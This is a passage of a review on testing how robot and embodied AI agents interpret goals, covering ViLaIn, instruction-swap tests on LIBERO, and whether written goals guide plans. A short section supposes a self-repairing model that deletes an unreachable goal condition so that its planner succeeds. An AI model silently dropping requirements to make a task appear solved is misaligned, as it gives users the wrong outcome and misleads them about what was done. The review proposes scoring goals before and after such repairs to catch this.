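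These results may not carry over to robots, because a web-research agent leaves a written record of its searches and reasoning, while a household robot's failure may depend on a few centimeters in a video. Also, none of the judges specifically compares the agent's understanding of the goal with the user's. The goal judge checks whether the outcome is right, so either a misread goal or a bad plan can lower the score.

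Jia and colleagues also had to leave out the two judges that evaluate plans for their coding and data-analysis agents, because those agents did not show their plans. A judge looking for misread goals would have the same problem with a robot that never states what it is trying to do.

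## Do these tests work for agents that see the scene or act directly?

The Embodied Agent Interface gives the language model a written list of the objects in the scene, whereas a robot with a camera has to find them first. Suppose someone says "serve a meal" and the robot's object detector misses a white plate on a white counter. The language model may then write ontop(chicken, table), the same goal GPT-4o wrote when the plate was on its list. A scoring program would mark both goals wrong in the same way, although fixing the first requires a better detector and fixing the second requires teaching the model how people serve food.

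A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm, often without writing down a goal. When there is no written goal to compare with the reference goal, researchers change the instruction and see whether the robot does something different.

### Goals from pictures

Shirai, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Interpreter for Robot Task Planning*, describe a system called ViLaIn that turns an instruction and a photograph into a PDDL problem. It works in three steps:

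1. An object detector finds the objects in the picture.
2. A captioning model describes each object, and GPT-4 uses the captions and positions to write the initial state.
3. GPT-4 writes the goal from the instruction, the detected objects and the initial state.

A classical planner then tries to solve the problem. If it returns an error, GPT-4 reads the message and repairs the file, up to twice.

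The test covered making a salad with two robot arms, stacking colored blocks, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about stacking disks on pegs by size. Each domain had only ten problems, and ViLaIn attempted each problem ten times with different examples in the prompt. The first three columns give recall in percent. "Complete" is the share of files that contained every reference object and condition.

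| | Objects | Initial state | Goal | Complete | Valid plan found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 100 | 93 | 93 | 71 | 99 |
| Blocks | 98 | 79 | 89 | 36 | 94 |
| Hanoi | 89 | 46 | 33 | 12 | 58 |

The last two columns show, as Planetarium did, that a file can be solvable but wrong. The planner solved 94% of the block problems, but only 36% of the files were complete. Because the scores measure only recall, even a "complete" file could contain wrong extra conditions.

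Scores in the goal column depend on object detection as well as goal interpretation. Shirai and colleagues found that one wrongly detected object could make several goal conditions wrong. If the red block should be on the blue one and the detector reports a green block that isn't there, GPT-4 may write a goal with red on green and green on blue. Both conditions are wrong, even if GPT-4 understood the instruction.

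The Hanoi problems show how much a goal can depend on the picture. All ten used the same instruction, which said that larger disks go below smaller ones but didn't name any disk, so GPT-4 had to get the names and sizes from the earlier steps. Goal recall was 33%. Poor perception probably explains part of this low recall, since recall for the initial state was only 46%, but GPT-4 may also have misapplied the rule, and ViLaIn tended to leave conditions out.

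A comparison could separate these causes. Write *v* for the images and, as before, *s* for the true initial scene, *l* for the instruction and *h* for the goal that the model writes:

- Written scene: (*s*, *l*) → *h*
- Pictures: (*v*, *l*) → *h*

If the model writes a wrong goal from both the pictures and a correct description of the scene, misperception cannot be the only cause. If it gets the goal wrong only from the pictures, it probably misperceived something. ViLaIn would be easy to test this way because its last step already takes a list of objects and facts, so someone would only have to replace the detected list with the correct one. The published scores come only from the picture version.

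*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of the same kind. The current version of the paper uses newer models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B. The test used three sets of problems: ViLaIn's ten block problems; 102 problems with real blocks, each photographed from four angles by a camera on a robot arm; and 150 simulated household tasks with about four to six images each. The researchers scored precision as well as recall for the objects, the initial state and the goal.

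Qwen3-VL was much worse at writing the initial state than at listing the objects or writing the goal. GPT-5.2 wrote the initial state about as well as the goal, or better. So seeing how the objects were arranged was the main difficulty for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. Describing the scene in words before writing the file helped Qwen3-VL but did little for GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation. Both models omitted correct facts more often than they added false ones, whereas the long goals that models wrote for VirtualHome showed the opposite pattern.

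The goal depends on the images as well as the text of the instruction, because it has to name objects and the model learns their names from the images. If the model never notices the red block, it cannot write on(red, blue). He and colleagues oversimplify by treating the goal as depending only on the text. The scores also combine block tasks with household tasks, so they don't show how often GPT-5.2 misread an ordinary kitchen request.

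Robots that repair their own files also complicate these tests. In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning*, Siburian, Shirai and colleagues (2025) connected a newer version of ViLaIn to a real two-armed robot. Its goal-writing step receives the instruction and the list of predicates, but not the picture, which should make misperception less likely to affect the goal. When the arms cannot carry out a plan, for example because they would collide, the model receives a failure report and revises the file. This raised the average success rate by 32.9% on five cooking tasks.

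Most of these repairs, such as adding the fact that the left arm can't reach the knife, should be harmless. But the file also contains the goal, so a model could respond to an unreachable bowl by deleting the condition that the cucumber go into it. The planner would then find a plan, and the robot would carry out the wrong task. Scoring the goal both before and after the repairs would catch this.

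### Changing the instruction and watching the robot

Most instruction-change tests use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated robot-arm tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Typical tasks are putting a can of soup in a basket or pushing a plate to the front of a stove. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) reports that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from small shifts in the objects' starting positions. A robot could therefore recognize the scene and repeat the movement that went with it.

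The ordinary success rate cannot expose this, but changing the instruction can. Imagine two robots that have both learned to put the soup in the basket. One follows the instruction and the other ignores it:

| Instruction | Robot that follows it | Robot that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the soup" | Takes the soup | Takes the soup |
| The same request in other words | Takes the soup | Takes the soup |
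| Blank or nonsense | Has no reason to prefer the soup | Takes the soup |
| "Pick up the tomato sauce" | Takes the sauce | Takes the soup |

Rewording alone doesn't tell them apart. The robot that ignores language gets a perfect score for understanding paraphrases.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried all three kinds of change. The researchers first used language models to reword the instructions for ten vision-language-action models. The average success rate fell by 25.3 percentage points, less than for almost any other change, such as moving the camera or the arm's starting position. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, while the older OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 26.8%.

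They conclude that the models are "largely insensitive to language variations". This seems too strong as a summary of the ten models, since rewording the instructions caused some losses, and a model that ignored its instruction completely would have had none. Some of the losses may also come from strange wording that might make a person hesitate too. In one example, the plate became "the flat surface used for holding food" and the stove became "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment".

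The evidence against OpenVLA-OFT is better. With a blank instruction, its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed. When Fei and colleagues changed both the instruction and the goal on that suite to a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In one run the model was asked for butter and picked up the alphabet soup, the target of the original task. In another it was asked for tomato sauce and reached for the butter.

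Those recordings matter because a model may have a low success rate after a swap for two reasons. It may have ignored the new instruction, or it may have tried to pick up the sauce and failed because it had never practiced reaching for that spot. A robot that moves straight to the old target isn't having trouble grasping the new one. A swap test should therefore record which object the robot approaches, as well as whether it succeeds.

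### How much can a robot do without being told?

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has numbers for a related test. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports what happened when every LIBERO instruction became a generic command such as "do something". The model was π0, with and without an added component called Residual Affordance Steering. The success rates, in percent, were:

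| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
| π0 with steering | 79.0 | 96.2 | 5.4 | 69.4 |

With the steering component, the robot completed 96% of the Object tasks without being given an instruction, so the information about what to do must have come from the scene. The component greatly improves the success rate, but a high score on this suite is weak evidence of goal interpretation, because a robot can score almost perfectly without an instruction to interpret.

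In the Goal suite, by contrast, all ten tasks share the same objects and layout, so a robot can't tell from the scene which one the person wants. A robot that always performed the same one of the ten tasks perfectly would succeed 10% of the time, and both versions of π0 scored below that. Goal is therefore the most useful of LIBERO's four suites for testing whether a robot reads its instruction, and an average over all four hides much of the Goal result.

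This makes one of the blank-instruction results puzzling. Fei and colleagues say that OpenVLA-OFT's performance fell significantly only on the Long suite. It should also have collapsed on the Goal suite, unless small differences in starting positions revealed the task.

The same table is also evidence against the idea that these models simply ignore language. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 succeeded on 94.2% of tasks with the original instructions. Its average with "do something" was about 26%, so the missing words apparently made a big difference, although the two studies may have used different settings. Some of that loss may come from disruption, though, since an instruction can affect a robot's behavior without the robot understanding it. Steering added no information about the goal, yet it more than doubled the success rate, so unfamiliar words had probably been interfering with movements that π0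 could already perform.

### Reading the 0% in LIBERO-PRO

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues report that models' success rates fell from above 90% on LIBERO to 0.0% on altered versions of its tasks. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, and changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings.

In one of their examples, they replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", and the arm moved almost exactly as before and took the salad dressing. In another, they removed the salad dressing from the scene, and the arm closed its gripper on empty air. These individual demonstrations don't show how often such behavior occurs.

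The 0.0% is weaker evidence about language than it looks. The sharpest failures came from moving the objects and from changing the task. A robot that reaches for the place where the bottle used to be has a problem with vision or movement, whether or not it understood the instruction. After objects had moved, π0.5 still succeeded on 38% of the Goal tasks while the other two models scored zero, and that difference may have nothing to do with reading instructions. Some of the changed tasks also introduced new sets of objects, so the scene changed too.

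The paper is also inconsistent about rewording. Its introduction describes the models as severely sensitive to small paraphrases, while its results section describes them as apparently stable and attributes the stability to overfitting. Its formula for a changed task alters the goal but not the instruction, presumably by mistake, so any robot that followed the instruction would fail if the formula were applied literally.

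In one demonstration, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction asked for both. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a lack of task understanding. However, the model may have understood the request and been unable to chain the two movements. Separating goal interpretation from plan execution is meant to distinguish these explanations, but the model produced no output that would show which is correct.

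Later papers have used LIBERO-Plus as a standard benchmark, and two of them clarify what its language score means. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) notes that the score comes only from reworded instructions, so it measures robustness to paraphrase. The score excludes the tests with blank instructions and swapped goals, which exposed a weakness in OpenVLA-OFT. The paper also notes that the official instructions in the six other categories end with a tag such as "table 1", so a drop on the table-texture test could come partly from this odd text.

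*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a two-level system in which a planner reads the instruction and passes simpler commands to a separate model that moves the arm. Rewordings of the instruction never reach the second model, so it can be very robust to paraphrase without understanding free-form language. For such a system, researchers could return to a more direct test and score the planner's commands before the arm moves.

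### What an audit of 105 papers found

In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 105 papers on embodied agents and asked what each experiment showed about the role language was supposed to play. One role is specification, which means setting the task that later behavior should satisfy. To test it, they propose varying how the task is formulated while keeping the scene and the agent's capabilities the same. If language sets the task, the agent's behavior should change when the formulation does.

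The swapped instruction follows this logic, which applies equally to a goal that a model has written for itself. The harder part is keeping capabilities the same. Asking for the sauce instead of the soup is a fair swap only if the robot can pick up both. Researchers can check this by testing each request in a scene where the robot has practiced it.

The audit found that 97 of the 105 papers (92.4%) changed the language-based component and reported an effect on behavior, and 85 (81.0%) included a matched comparison against the main alternative explanation. This testing is more careful than the LIBERO results might suggest, but only 21 papers used language for specification. A paper counted toward the 92.4% if it tested any of the jobs it gave to language, such as choosing skills or describing the scene, so that figure doesn't show how many papers tested whether the robot had the right goal.

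The figures also have limits, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They chose papers to cover a range of mechanisms, not to represent the whole field, and one author led the coding, without a measure of agreement between coders.

Benchmarks give goal interpretation even less attention. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 benchmarks by five abilities: perceiving, anticipating, planning, acting and verifying. It finds that most explicit evaluation concerns acting, while only five benchmarks assess anticipation and three assess verification. The five abilities don't include working out what the person wants, and the paper's formula for an agent's decisions takes the goal as given.

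### Does the agent act on the goal it wrote?

Even when a model writes a goal, the goal may not affect what it does next. Guo and colleagues warn that a readable intermediate step may be wrong or go unused. In a full run, the prompt may contain a camera image and a request for the next action, but not the goal the model wrote during the goal-interpretation test. A good score on that test then shows that the model can state the goal when prompted, not that the goal guides the robot.

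How serious this is depends on the system. In ViLaIn and LLM+P, the planner works from the written goal and never reads the instruction, so the written goal must guide the plan. In Li and colleagues' pipeline test, the model may also use other clues when it plans, such as the task's name. If a robot goes straight from images to movements, its answer to "What is your goal?" in a separate conversation may be unrelated to its actions.

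A direct test would be to edit the written goal and see whether the plan follows:

1. Choose a scene where two goals are about equally easy, such as putting the chicken on a plate or in a bowl.
2. Ask the model to interpret "put the chicken on the plate" and save its goal, *h*.
3. Change one condition to make a second goal, *h*′, with the bowl in place of the plate.
4. Have the model plan once from *h* and once from *h*′, with everything else in the prompt the same.
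5. Check every plan against both goals.

The effect of the edit is

P(plan achieves *h*′, given *h*′) − P(plan achieves *h*′, given *h*).

If the model ignores the written goal, this is zero. Some plans will change by chance or because any edit disturbs the model, so the test also needs a version in which the conditions appear in a different order but mean the same thing. Another version should leave the original instruction out, to check that the model can plan for the bowl at all. Here are some invented results for 100 runs of each version:

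| Prompt | Plate | Bowl | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and original goal | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Instruction and edited goal | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Edited goal only | 3 | 77 | 20 |

The edit raises the number of bowl plans by 28 when the instruction is present and by 75 when it is absent. This model can follow a written goal, but when the goal conflicts with the instruction, it usually follows the instruction. That may be sensible, since the person asked for the plate. But a mistake in the written goal would then often have no effect on the plan, so the goal's score would be a poor predictor of what the model will do.

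Li and colleagues' pipeline test was a rough version of this experiment. Action-sequencing success dropped for all 15 models, which suggests that the written goal had some influence. But they judged the plans only against the reference goal, so a model that wrote the wrong goal and then produced a plan that met the reference goal counted as an ordinary success. Checking the same plans against the models' written goals would show how often this happened, without any new runs.

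The closest result for a robot that moves directly from images comes from ECoT, a vision-language-action model that writes out its current plan, object positions and the robot's state before it acts. People can correct this text during a run. Guo and colleagues count these corrections as evidence that the text affects what the robot does, but not as evidence that it explains the robot's overall success. The corrected text includes details such as where an object is, so a robot that responds to corrections could still fail to respond to an edited goal.
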